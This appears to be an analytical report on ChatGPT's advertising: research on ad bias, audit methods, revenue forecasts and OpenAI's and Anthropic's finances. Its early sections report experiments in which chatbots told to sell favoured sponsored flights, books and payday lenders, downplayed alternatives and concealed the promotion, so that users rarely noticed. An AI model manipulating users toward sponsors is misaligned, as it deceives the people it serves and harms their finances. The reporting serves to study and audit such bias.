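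One result suggests that keeping sponsors' identities from the model is a better safeguard than instructing it to be fair. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case. A company that tells its model about sponsors therefore can't assume that an instruction to be fair will cancel the effect. If the model never learns who the sponsors are, as OpenAI says is the case in ChatGPT, that information can't influence its answers.

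Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the main tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero, respectively. A table shows the user both prices, which probably makes the worse deal hard to recommend. But price comparisons don't help someone who shouldn't take out a loan at all, and both OpenAI models named a payday lender in all 100 of their trials.

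The replication also shows how fragile such measurements are. Maier and colleagues used another language model to classify the answers, and at first gave it too little room to finish its reasoning, which made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7%.

Both groups influenced the models only through prompts, and neither tested GPT-5.6 Luna, which answers everyday questions on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. Their results show how a model may behave if a company asks it to sell. OpenAI says it doesn't ask ChatGPT to do so.

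### People follow the advice and rarely notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people follow biased recommendations. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant chose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated one in five books as sponsored, so someone who chose blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

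| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

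(The last column is the average share of the books participants named as promoted that really were sponsored. It counts people who noticed no bias as zero.)

The neutral chatbot did about as well for sponsors as the search engine, so chatting in itself made little difference. The large effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. On average, the persuading chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book. The assistant in Anthropic's sleep example could favor a mattress in the same way.

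The labels helped less than one might hope. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant, though the labels may still have had an effect. Based on the published standard errors, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The timing also weakens the comparison. The researchers tested the unlabeled version in January and the labeled one on 9–11 February, just after the Super Bowl and as ChatGPT's ads began, when some participants may have been unusually alert to ads in chatbots.

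Participants mostly stood by their choices. They could take $1 instead of the book, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else, so the persuasion may have created real interest. After the researchers explained which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

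The study covered one shopping session and one cheap product. People might be more careful with a mortgage, or they might rely on the chatbot more because mortgages are harder to understand. Choosing sponsors at random may also have made the effect smaller than it would be in practice, because a real advertiser would target the readers most likely to want its book.

### Could software catch what people miss?

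Software can find some ads that people overlook. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate the exact words of an ad that another model had blended into its answer. These detectors were very effective and mostly kept working when the advertising style changed, but other detectors in the study were brittle to such changes. The researchers conclude that a practical ad blocker for chatbots will need more work on efficiency.

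A detector of this kind looks for promotional passages, so it may miss a model that leaves out the cheaper option or gives it one dull sentence. Ordinary tests of answer quality may not help much either. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of the subject, models that had to serve ads while answering scored only about 2% lower on certain benchmarks.

### These experiments don't measure ChatGPT's ads

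The tests of woven-in promotion, including the book experiment that produced the 61.2% figure, do not measure the effect of ChatGPT's ads. In the flight and book experiments, the model that gave the advice also had information about which products had sponsors and a reason to promote them. OpenAI says the model that writes ChatGPT's answers has neither.

The neutral chatbot in the book experiment is somewhat closer to ChatGPT because it didn't argue for the sponsored books. But it included those books in its recommendations, whereas ChatGPT shows an ad below its recommendations.

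In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a short ad to 258 conversations while keeping the chatbot's answers the same. They placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a "Sponsored" label. People compared the placements in pairs, making 18,576 judgments in all on questions such as how naturally the text read and which version they preferred.

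When ads were labeled, people's preference shifted toward ads at the end of the response, which supports OpenAI's decision to put its ads there. But people also tended to like ads less in places where they were easier to notice. Because advertisers pay to be noticed, OpenAI will be under some pressure to move ads to places users like less. The ads during image generation may be an early example.

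This study can't show whether ads change advice, because the researchers deliberately kept the advice fixed. Its ads were also about 25 words long and appeared within the text, without the separate box, logo and image that ChatGPT's ads have.

### What outsiders have checked

The largest academic study of ChatGPT's real ads looked at who sees them. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, who discuss the findings in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), ran the study with Ro Encarnación. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races, and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's responses, as OpenAI had promised.

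Accounts with lower household incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds of getting an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of income, or by more than 60% for an extra $50,000. The researchers couldn't tell why, and they didn't conclude that OpenAI targets poorer people. The pattern matters for answer independence because, if ads turn out to affect answers, people with less money might get more of the affected ones.

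*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), a commercial study, is the only large count of how often advertisers appear in the answers above their ads. SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking brands in AI search, ran 50,006 shopping-related prompts in the United States in July. ChatGPT showed an ad on 12,974 of them. The answer mentioned the advertiser in 4.44% of those cases and cited its website in 3.63%.

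These low figures are evidence against crude favoritism. If ChatGPT regularly worked its advertisers into its answers, they would probably appear in more than one of every 20 or so. But Deda had no comparison group without ads, so the figures can't rule out a small bias. Without ads, the rate might still have been 4.44%, or it might have been 3%. Some overlap would also occur without any favoritism. Booking.com bought 63% of the travel ads in the sample, and an answer about hotels may well name it whether or not it advertises.

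As of early December, no one appears to have published an independent audit comparing ChatGPT's answers with and without ads. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called for regular audits in January, arguing that users can't check for themselves whether a company has tilted the answers.

### How an audit could work

Auditors would give the same prompts to accounts that can show ads and accounts that can't, and count how often each brand appears in the answers.

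A free account and a Plus account may use different models, so a difference between their answers might have nothing to do with ads. The free plan's Ads-Free option is a better comparison, although it lacks some tools and the auditors would have to confirm that the same model answers with and without ads. They should randomly assign new accounts to the two groups, use them in the same place at the same time, and keep memory and personalization off at first. Web search settings have to match too. In *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in AI search, Perplexity almost never mentioned an insurer when search was off.

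The prompts should include questions for which the best advice is free, such as "Why do I keep waking at 3 a.m.?", to test whether ChatGPT has become more inclined to suggest buying something at all. Auditors can use shopping questions, such as "Which mattress should I buy?", to check whether an advertiser gets extra mentions. They could also record which brand comes first, how many words each one gets, and whether the answer criticizes only the advertiser's rivals.

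A test of whether ads change ChatGPT's answers needs to repeat each prompt many times, because the answers vary even without ads. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) ran one question about products for athletes ten times, and three competing brands appeared in nine, eight and six of the answers. Someone who asked only once with ads and once without could easily mistake this variation for an ad's effect.

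A small bias also takes a large sample to detect. Suppose ChatGPT mentions advertisers in 4.44% of answers without ads and 5.44% with them. By the usual formula, auditors would need about 7,400 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Repetitions of the same prompt aren't fully independent, so auditors would need more answers than that. This is still feasible, since the study of simulated accounts included 127,000 conversations.

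Models favor some brands even without advertising, which would make the audit's results harder to interpret. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, the most popular fifth of brands received about 40% of the traced mentions on Gemini. Popular brands also tend to have large advertising budgets, so a correlation between advertising and mentions would be weak evidence that ads changed the model's advice. The audit therefore needs to use the same prompts in both groups.

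Even a well-run comparison of accounts with and without ads could miss the most worrying kind of bias. If OpenAI trained one model to favor sponsors and used it for everyone, both groups would get the same biased answers. Auditors could look for this by tracking how often brands appear in answers before and after they start advertising. Suppose a mattress brand goes from 10% of answers to 14% after it starts advertising, while similar brands that never advertise go from 10% to 11%. The extra 3 percentage points would be suspicious, though a popular new mattress might also explain them.

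Counting brands is easy to automate, but judging tone is harder. Ai and colleagues had leading language models compare pairs of responses, and even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the order of the pair changed. Auditors would probably want people to make at least some of those judgments.

Biased product decisions would be the hardest to detect from outside, because every user may get the new version at about the same time and OpenAI changes ChatGPT for many other reasons. To address this problem, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggested strictly separating the teams that optimize ads from the teams that align models, or try to make them serve people's interests. An auditor would need access to the company's internal records to check that separation.

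### What users said before they saw the ads

Forrester, a market research firm, polled 409 users of AI chatbots and similar services on 6–9 February, as ChatGPT's ads were about to start. It found that 83% would keep using free versions despite ads, and 6% would switch to a paid plan. Respondents disliked ads that made it hard to tell information from promotion, and didn't want companies to use or sell their personal data without permission.

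The poll has several weaknesses. Participants came from Forrester's own online community in the United States, Britain and Canada, and the firm didn't weight the answers to represent those countries. The 6% amounts to about 25 people. Forrester's article also doesn't give the wording of the question, which matters because "Would you keep using it?" and "Would you trust it as much?" could get very different answers. Most participants hadn't yet seen ads in ChatGPT and were predicting how they would react.

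A later set of experiments, *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), used a simulated version of ChatGPT with ads. Free users preferred this version to a subscription, while paying users preferred to keep paying. This fits Forrester's result, but participants were told to imagine that the version with ads had ChatGPT's full capabilities, which the real free plan lacks. The experiments also measured which plan people wanted, and someone can prefer a free service without trusting it more.

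### What OpenAI's trust figures leave out

On 26 March, 45 days after the first ads, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics, low dismissal rates of ads" and said the ads were becoming more relevant. It cited these results as support for expanding beyond the United States. OpenAI has far better data on this than anyone else, and a severe loss of trust would probably have shown up in it. But OpenAI gave no numbers in the statement and didn't define its terms.

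"Trust metrics" could mean answers to a survey, how often people return, or how often they ask about personal matters. OpenAI didn't say whether it compared people who saw ads with similar people who didn't. Without that comparison, a better model released during the same weeks could hide a loss of trust caused by the ads. It's also unclear whether the figures include people who stopped using ChatGPT. If the most distrustful users leave, average trust among those who remain can stay the same or rise.

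The dismissal rate depends on whether OpenAI counts showings or users. If every user sees 100 ads in a month and hides one, the rate is 1% of showings, although 100% of users have hidden an ad. A low rate also doesn't mean that people like the ads, since ignoring an ad takes less effort than hiding it. Deda reports that people clicked 1.3% of the ads in SE Ranking's own ChatGPT campaigns. If dismissals are also rare, most showings get neither a click nor a dismissal, and OpenAI learns little from them about what people thought of the ads.

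Stable trust doesn't show that a chatbot's answers are independent of ads. In the book experiment, only 22% of the people the chatbot was told to persuade reported any bias, and participants who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search engine. People can also lose trust in good answers because an ad below them looks suspicious. OpenAI would therefore need to measure both the answers and what people think of them.

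### Why people can dislike ads and stay

People can dislike ads and still use ChatGPT, so surveys that find widespread dislike of ads don't conflict with its continued growth. For example, someone on the free plan who would pay only $3 a month to remove ads has good reason not to pay $20 for Plus. That person will keep the ads they dislike unless they prefer the lower limits of the Ads-Free option.

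Users may also stay with a chatbot because switching could mean losing old conversations and whatever it has stored about them. Forrester expected frequent users to stay because they have built their habits around the tool. People can also keep using a chatbot while trusting it less. Someone might still ask ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet but check elsewhere before buying the mattress it recommends. Total user numbers wouldn't show this loss of trust, which is the kind Altman and Anthropic both warned about.

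## Can ChatGPT ads reach $100 billion a year by 2030?

They probably can't. ChatGPT's ads started faster than Google's or Facebook's did, but they will earn less than half of what OpenAI forecast for 2026, so every later target now requires steeper growth. The business could still be very large even if it falls far short of $100 billion.

### What OpenAI told investors

Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) gives the leaked forecast for each year.

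| Year | Forecast ad revenue | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | – |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 |

The last figure assumes that OpenAI's products will have 2.75 billion weekly users by then. The Information reported slightly different projections of $2.4 billion for 2026 and $102 billion for 2030, and put OpenAI's total revenue for 2030 at $284 billion. Ads would therefore supply about 35% of the company's revenue that year. In 2026, they will supply less than 3% of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected.

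The Information's columnist doubted that anyone could take a 2030 revenue forecast seriously, and cited investor Jim Chanos's suggestion that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses".

Some forecasts credited to outside analysts are most likely OpenAI's own. PPC Land (2026) credits the bank Barclays with projecting ad revenue of $2.4 billion for 2026 and $102 billion for 2030. Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* credits the research firm Enders Analysis with projecting $25 billion for 2028, $53 billion for 2029 and $102 billion for 2030. Both sets of figures closely match OpenAI's forecast.

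### From $1 to $36 a user

Ad revenue of $100 billion a year from 2.75 billion users would be about $36 per user. At the August 2026 run rate, it was about $1 per user. To grow ad revenue a hundredfold from that rate, OpenAI would need 2.75 times as many users and about 36 times as much revenue from each.

The user target is the easier part. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by more than 40% between July 2025 and August 2026, and reaching 2.75 billion by late 2030 would require growth of slightly less than 30% a year.

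Revenue of $36 per user isn't unheard of either. According to The Information, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was making about $50 billion a quarter from ads around the end of 2025. Roughly 3.5 billion people use at least one of its apps every day, so that is about $57 a year for each of them. (Meta counts daily users and OpenAI counts weekly ones. A weekly count for Meta would be larger, which would bring its figure closer to $36.)

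OpenAI forecasts that ChatGPT will reach $100 billion a year in ad revenue by the fifth year of its ad business, which would be faster than Meta or Google. Meta began building its ad business in 2007 and first earned more than $100 billion a year from ads in 2021. Google launched AdWords, its system for selling search ads, in 2000 and passed the same mark in 2018.

OpenAI would also need more from each American than the worldwide average. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm EMARKETER, takes the target to mean about $50 billion a year from the United States, PPC Land reported. That is almost $150 for every person in the country, including those who never use ChatGPT.

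At a CPM of $25, the price a few weeks after launch, each ad shown earns 2.5 cents, so OpenAI would have to show the average user about 1,450 ads a year, or four a day, to earn the $36. In mid-2025 the average user sent only three to four messages a day. Nearly every answer would need an ad, including answers about homework and answers to Plus subscribers, who see no ads. At the opening CPM of $60, fewer than two ads a day would be enough. Reaching the forecast would therefore take higher prices, much heavier use, several ads per answer, or some combination.

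### What the ads will earn in 2026

The latest run rate, $3 billion, is higher than the $2.5 billion forecast for 2026. But the forecast was for the whole year's revenue, and for most of the year the ads earned money much more slowly.

The rough estimate below of the year's ad revenue assumes that the run rate rose in a straight line between the figures OpenAI has disclosed. Sales began on 9 February, and the run rate passed $100 million by 26 March, $1 billion by 31 August and $3 billion on 30 November, Cyber Monday. The estimate also assumes that the run rate stays at the Cyber Monday level through December.

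| Period | Run rate at start and end | Revenue earned |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February – 26 March | $0 to $100 million | $6 million |
| 26 March – 31 August | $100 million to $1 billion | $238 million |
| 31 August – 30 November | $1 billion to $3 billion | $499 million |
| December | $3 billion throughout | $255 million |
| **Total** | | **$998 million** |

This estimate is generous because fast-growing revenue usually follows an upward-bending curve, which lies below the straight lines. The December assumption is even more generous. According to iProUP's *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026), Friar confirmed that the $3 billion was based on a single day's sales and said it was too early to know whether the pace would last.

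Friar's other figure, a run rate of $2 billion shortly before the holidays, lowers the estimate. If ads reached that rate in mid-November, the total is about $0.9 billion, or about $0.8 billion if they also returned to that rate after Cyber Monday. To reach $2.5 billion, ads would have to earn about $57 million a day throughout December, seven times what they earned on Cyber Monday.

Other estimates for parts of the year need similar care. PPC Land's estimate that ads earned about $11.5 million in their first six weeks assumes the full $100 million annual pace from the first day. Digiday's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) put revenue for the first eight months of the year at about $330 million, which matches a steady climb from 1 January. The straight lines above give a lower figure, about $244 million, because ads started in February and revenue was still small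 in March.

The analytics service AdClarity estimated that advertisers spent $70.7 million on ChatGPT ads in October, about half of what the lower estimates imply for that month. iProUP notes that AdClarity's figure doesn't represent OpenAI's worldwide revenue, so the gap may only reflect spending that AdClarity doesn't track.

### How fast they would have to grow next

OpenAI planned to multiply its ad revenue by about 2.5 every year from 2026 to 2030. Starting from $0.9 billion, it would have to more than triple that revenue every year to reach $100 billion. Digiday calculated almost the same growth rate in August, starting from $1 billion.

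OpenAI's forecast of $11 billion for 2027 will be tested sooner. If the run rate starts that year at $2 billion, it would have to double about every three months and end the year above $30 billion to meet the forecast. It has grown faster than that so far, doubling about every seven weeks between late March and the end of August, then again in about 11 weeks. If it kept doubling every 11 weeks, OpenAI would comfortably pass its 2027 target.

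But growth has already slowed, and some of it came from steps OpenAI can't repeat. *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026) reported that advertisers in 63 countries could buy ads by 24 September, up from one country in April. The number of advertisers rose from tens of thousands in August to more than 100,000 by December. Much of the easy expansion is therefore over, so more of the growth will have to come from existing advertisers spending more.

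That average is still small. A run rate of $2 billion divided among 100,000 advertisers is $20,000 a year each. At the same average, $100 billion would take 5 million advertisers. (The 100,000 includes everyone who has ever used the service, so those still active probably spend more.)

### Google and Facebook started in an emptier market

In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026), who wrote a book on Google's rise, estimated in early September that OpenAI's ads would earn about half a billion dollars in their first full year. Adjusted for inflation, Google earned $169 million in the first year after launching AdWords, and Facebook earned $80 million after it started selling ads in its news feed.

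Battelle then estimated that if OpenAI matched Google's growth over Google's first five years, it would fall $67 billion short of its forecast, which leaves about $33 billion a year. That result depends heavily on the starting point. If he scaled up his starting figure of half a billion dollars, he was assuming 66-fold growth, and the same growth from $0.9 billion would give about $59 billion. Even after a strong autumn, OpenAI would have to grow faster than Google did in its early years to reach $100 billion.

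Battelle doubts that OpenAI can match Google, because the ad market has changed. In 2001, companies spent less than 5% of their marketing budgets on digital ads, and Google and Facebook grew as advertisers moved money there from newspapers and television. Digital ads now account for more than 70% of all ad spending, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple collect 63% of the digital total. OpenAI has to win money from large, experienced companies that will defend their share.

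Netflix, a more recent example of a popular service adding advertising, introduced ads in late 2022. The Information cited an EMARKETER projection of $3.26 billion for Netflix's American ad revenue in 2026. ChatGPT may reach that amount much faster, but Netflix shows that a large audience doesn't quickly produce $100 billion, or even $10 billion, a year in ad revenue.

### What EMARKETER's 90% shortfall refers to

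The best-known outside forecast is *US AI Advertising Forecast 2026* (Elliott, 2026), which EMARKETER published on 4 June. It projects that American companies will spend $68.25 billion on advertising in and around AI by 2030, mostly on ads beside AI content, such as ordinary search ads next to Google's AI summaries. It projects that standalone chatbots, including ChatGPT, will take in less than $1 billion in the United States in 2026 and $5.41 billion in 2030.

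In July, news outlets reported this as a 90% shortfall. The percentage comes from comparing EMARKETER's $5.41 billion forecast with the roughly $50 billion that Elliott thinks OpenAI expects from the United States in 2030. Both amounts cover only US revenue, and Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI’s ad strategy faces a major reality check* states that EMARKETER did not forecast OpenAI's worldwide revenue.

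Some coverage left out these limits. TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026) describes the $5.41 billion as a worldwide figure and applies the 90% miss to the 2026 target. Missing that target by 90% would mean revenue of only $250 million for the whole year, and the ads had probably earned that much by early September.

Reports also differ on which products the $5.41 billion covers. Goodwin's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads could miss $100 billion revenue target* includes Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine. Elliott's report and the notes to EMARKETER (2026) put AI Mode in a separate category. The notes list ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Amazon's Rufus as examples of chatbots, and describe a scenario in which chatbot ads take much of the money that would otherwise go to Google's AI search products. EMARKETER therefore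 treats the boundary between the categories as uncertain.

Elliott gives several reasons for his low number:

- A chatbot has room for fewer ads than a page of search results. Even his own forecast would require an ad in nearly every commercial answer.
- He expects ChatGPT's CPM to fall to about $15 by 2030.
- He thinks most people will use AI mainly through Google, so most of the places to show ads will be there too.

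EMARKETER kept the forecast after OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate. In EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026), Elliott praised the "amazing speed" of the growth but called the 2026 target "all but impossible", and he was almost certainly right about the target.

His forecast for 2030 looks less secure. The advertising group WPP estimates that the United States accounts for 60% of the world's spending on AI search ads. If the American share of ChatGPT's ad revenue is similar, its American run rate before the holidays was about $1.2 billion. That would need to grow only 4.5-fold in four years to equal the $5.41 billion that EMARKETER expects for *all* chatbots, so growth would have to slow very sharply for the forecast to hold. But OpenAI would need about 42-fold growth to earn $50 billion from Americans, so its forecast could be much too high even if EMARKETER's is much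 too low.

### What advertisers paid, and what they got

OpenAI initially charged advertisers $60 per thousand showings and asked each to commit at least $200,000 to $250,000. A $250,000 budget should have bought more than 4 million showings, but OpenAI didn't have nearly enough to sell. Digiday's *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves* describes one advertiser that could spend only $2,500 of its $250,000 in four weeks. An agency executive said OpenAI could place only about $100 of ads per client per week until mid-April. When advertisers asked for their unspent budgets back, OpenAI's staff struggled to see why. Some large brands told their agencies they wouldn't return without an intermediary they trusted.

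The low early revenue is weak evidence about demand, because OpenAI was showing ads to a small part of the eligible audience and screening out many conversations. Advertisers couldn't have spent much more even if they had wanted to.

The CPM fell from $60 to $25 by mid-April, which Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, treats as a warning for the 2030 target. The fall does suggest that few advertisers thought ads in ChatGPT were worth the original price. But $60 was an opening price for a small test, and prices normally fall when a seller has more to sell and wants smaller customers. OpenAI dropped the minimum spend when self-service buying began in May.

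CPM has since become a less useful guide, because by August most campaigns paid for clicks or for results such as sales. On those campaigns, OpenAI earns less from badly matched ads because fewer people click on them. SE Ranking's own campaigns had a click rate of 1.3%. At that rate and a hypothetical price of $3 per click, showing an ad a thousand times would earn OpenAI $39. With half as many clicks, it would earn $19.50.

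Advertisers' results have been mixed. In the spring, one agency's client found ChatGPT's ads nearly as efficient as Google ads on searches that don't name a brand, a strong result for a new product, but from only one client. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, agencies were complaining on LinkedIn by late August that the ads weren't performing.

That same week OpenAI publicized an online shop's threefold return on its ad spending over 28 days. "Return" here normally means sales, not profit. If the shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, $1 of advertising brings in $3 of sales and 90 cents of margin, a loss of 10 cents. If it keeps 40 cents, it makes a profit of 20 cents. OpenAI didn't give the shop's margin, so it's unclear whether the ads were profitable.

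Future revenue depends most on whether advertisers come back once the novelty has gone. In AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*, an agency executive said clients saw value in being early. The measurement company Lifesight said it needed about six months of data to judge the ads' wider effect, and that the money would stay in "test" budgets until then. In *ChatGPT ad delivery struggles are testing advertiser patience*, Digiday's Krystal Scanlon likewise expected advertisers to put up with the frustrating delivery problems because they feared missing out.

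Test budgets can lift the run rate quickly without showing that the ads work. A company may spend $20,000 to find out whether ChatGPT brings in customers, and then stop. (OpenAI did tell AdExchanger that its $1 billion excluded the free credits it had given many advertisers, so that figure at least reflects money they really spent.)

### Why optimists think chatbot ads could be worth more

The best reason for optimism is that people tell ChatGPT what they want, while Meta mostly has to infer it from what they watch and like. A search engine gets a few words, such as "running shoes", but a ChatGPT user may explain that she has wide feet and sore knees, can spend $120 and is running a marathon in April. A shop with the right shoe should be willing to pay much more to reach her than to reach someone scrolling through holiday photos.

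In Digiday's *WPP forecasts AI search ads to become fastest growing channel in advertising*, Andy Arnett of the media agency Incubeta argues that this context should make each showing of an ad more valuable. WPP expects AI search ads to bring in about $100 billion a year by the end of the decade.

Elliott answers that search ads worked because people were already looking for something to buy. Many ChatGPT users are fixing code or drafting an email, and an ad gets in their way. Both arguments can be right. The runner's conversation may be worth a great deal to advertisers, but OpenAI also needs enough conversations like hers.

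OpenAI has room to show more ads in shopping chats. In SE Ranking's July test, only about 26% of shopping-related prompts in the United States produced an ad. If every shopping prompt did, OpenAI could show nearly four times as many ads without adding any to other kinds of chat. Combined with 2.75 times as many users, that would raise August's revenue about tenfold. Reaching $100 billion would take a further ninefold or tenfold increase, from higher prices, more ads per answer or more shopping in ChatGPT.

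Raising prices may be difficult. Elliott expects them to fall, and many of the next 1.75 billion users will live in countries where advertisers pay much less than in the United States, so user growth could lower average revenue per user. Showing ads on the remaining 74% of shopping prompts could also mean accepting less relevant ads, which fewer people would click.

OpenAI would also have to take a lot of money from its competitors. The consultancy Madison & Wall expects all search advertising to bring in $298 billion worldwide in 2026, so OpenAI's target equals about a third of that market. WPP's $100 billion figure covers the whole category, including Google's AI search, so OpenAI would need nearly all of it. Such a large share is hard to imagine, because Google can sell ads in its own AI products to companies that already buy its search ads.

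More ads could also reduce the trust that leads people to share personal details with ChatGPT. In an Ipsos survey cited in EMARKETER's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year* (2026), 63% of consumers agreed that ads made them trust AI search results less, and 24% disagreed. Arnett warned that a major scandal over unsafe AI answers would slow spending quickly.

People also spent less time in ChatGPT during the first months of ads. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that the average daily user's time there fell 18%, from 25.2 minutes a day in early March to 20.6 in mid-May. Digiday found no direct link to the ads, and faster or better answers can shorten visits without driving users away. But shorter visits leave fewer chances to show ads, so OpenAI would have to earn more from each ad.

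## Do customers and users explain the opposite choices?

Customers and users explain most of the difference. Anthropic earns its money mainly from businesses and would gain very little from ads today, while OpenAI has about a billion users who pay nothing. But Microsoft and Google have made choices that don't fully fit this explanation, so values and product design may also play a part.

### The two companies' finances

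Anthropic had to publish detailed financial accounts before it could sell shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, covers the November amendment to its S-1, and the research firm Sacra adds more detail in its company profile, *Anthropic*. OpenAI is still privately held, so its figures come mostly from leaks. The main reports are Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, and 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese news report.

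In the table, "filed" means the figure comes from Anthropic's S-1 or its amendment, "reported" means it comes from a press report based on leaks or unnamed people, and "stated" means the company said it publicly.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion (filed) | About $12 billion (calculated from reports) |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion (filed) | About $10 billion (reported) |
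| Annualized run rate | $80 billion, end of October (Sacra's estimate) | About $50 billion, end of November (reported) |
| Sources of revenue | Metered usage 79%, subscriptions 21%, January–September (filed) | Subscriptions, business contracts, metered usage and ads; ads under 3% of 2026 revenue (estimate) |
| Operating result, second quarter | Profit of $974 million (filed) | Unpublished |
| Operating result, third quarter | Loss of $567 million (filed) | Loss of about $13.5 billion (reported) |
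| Cash flow | $6.6 billion in from operations, January–September (filed) | $45 billion out, whole of 2026 (reported forecast) |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of September | $131.9 billion (filed) | Over $100 billion in cash (reported) |
| Spending commitments, mostly computing | About $895 billion, half of it before 2031 (filed) | About $750 billion through 2030 (reported) |
| Weekly users | Unpublished | 1.2 billion, November (stated) |
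| Share of users who pay | Unpublished | About 8%, December (calculated from company figures) |

The run rates are the least comparable figures here. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of metered sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the results (Willison, 2026, quoting Reuters Breakingviews). OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Third-quarter revenue is safer to compare, and Anthropic's was about 70% larger than OpenAI's.

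Their losses differ much more. For every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, OpenAI lost about $1.35 and Anthropic about 3 cents. Anthropic's small loss also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations, and without those it would have made an operating profit. (The cash flow figures exaggerate the gap somewhat. Cash from operations leaves out money spent on buildings and equipment, which "cash burn" normally includes.)

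But Anthropic still needs to make money. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than the $67.8 billion it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It can meet them because it expects to keep growing and has raised a lot of money from investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received about $91.6 billion from its stock market listing, plus about $26 billion from a separate sale of shares to seven technology companies, before fees.

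OpenAI also has plenty of cash for now. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet in early December. But it expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027, and it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Its run rate had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below its own expectations, so it has good reason to want another source of income.

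### Who pays

PitchBook (2026) and Morningstar both put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80%. The S-1's 79% is the share from metered usage, so it reflects how customers pay rather than who they are. Many subscriptions also belong to businesses, so consumers probably account for at most a fifth of revenue.

A third way to divide Anthropic's revenue is by customer size. About 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000, brought in 74% of revenue over the 12 months to September. Sacra attributes the other 26% to about 40 million smaller customers. That is about $9.2 billion, or $230 each. ChatGPT's ads were bringing in less than $2 a year per weekly user before the holidays. At that rate, Anthropic would gain as much from persuading one free user to become an average small customer as from showing ads to more than 130 people.

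OpenAI has many more people to persuade to pay. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were paying in early December. In February OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, over 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, so roughly 6.6% paid. The share has risen since ads began. The ads may have led some people to upgrade, but so could the cheap Go plan and better models.

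That leaves about 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay, though the true number of people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, one person with several accounts or devices can count more than once. Duplicates make OpenAI's ad revenue per person look smaller than it is, but don't change its total ad revenue.

### What people do with ChatGPT and Claude

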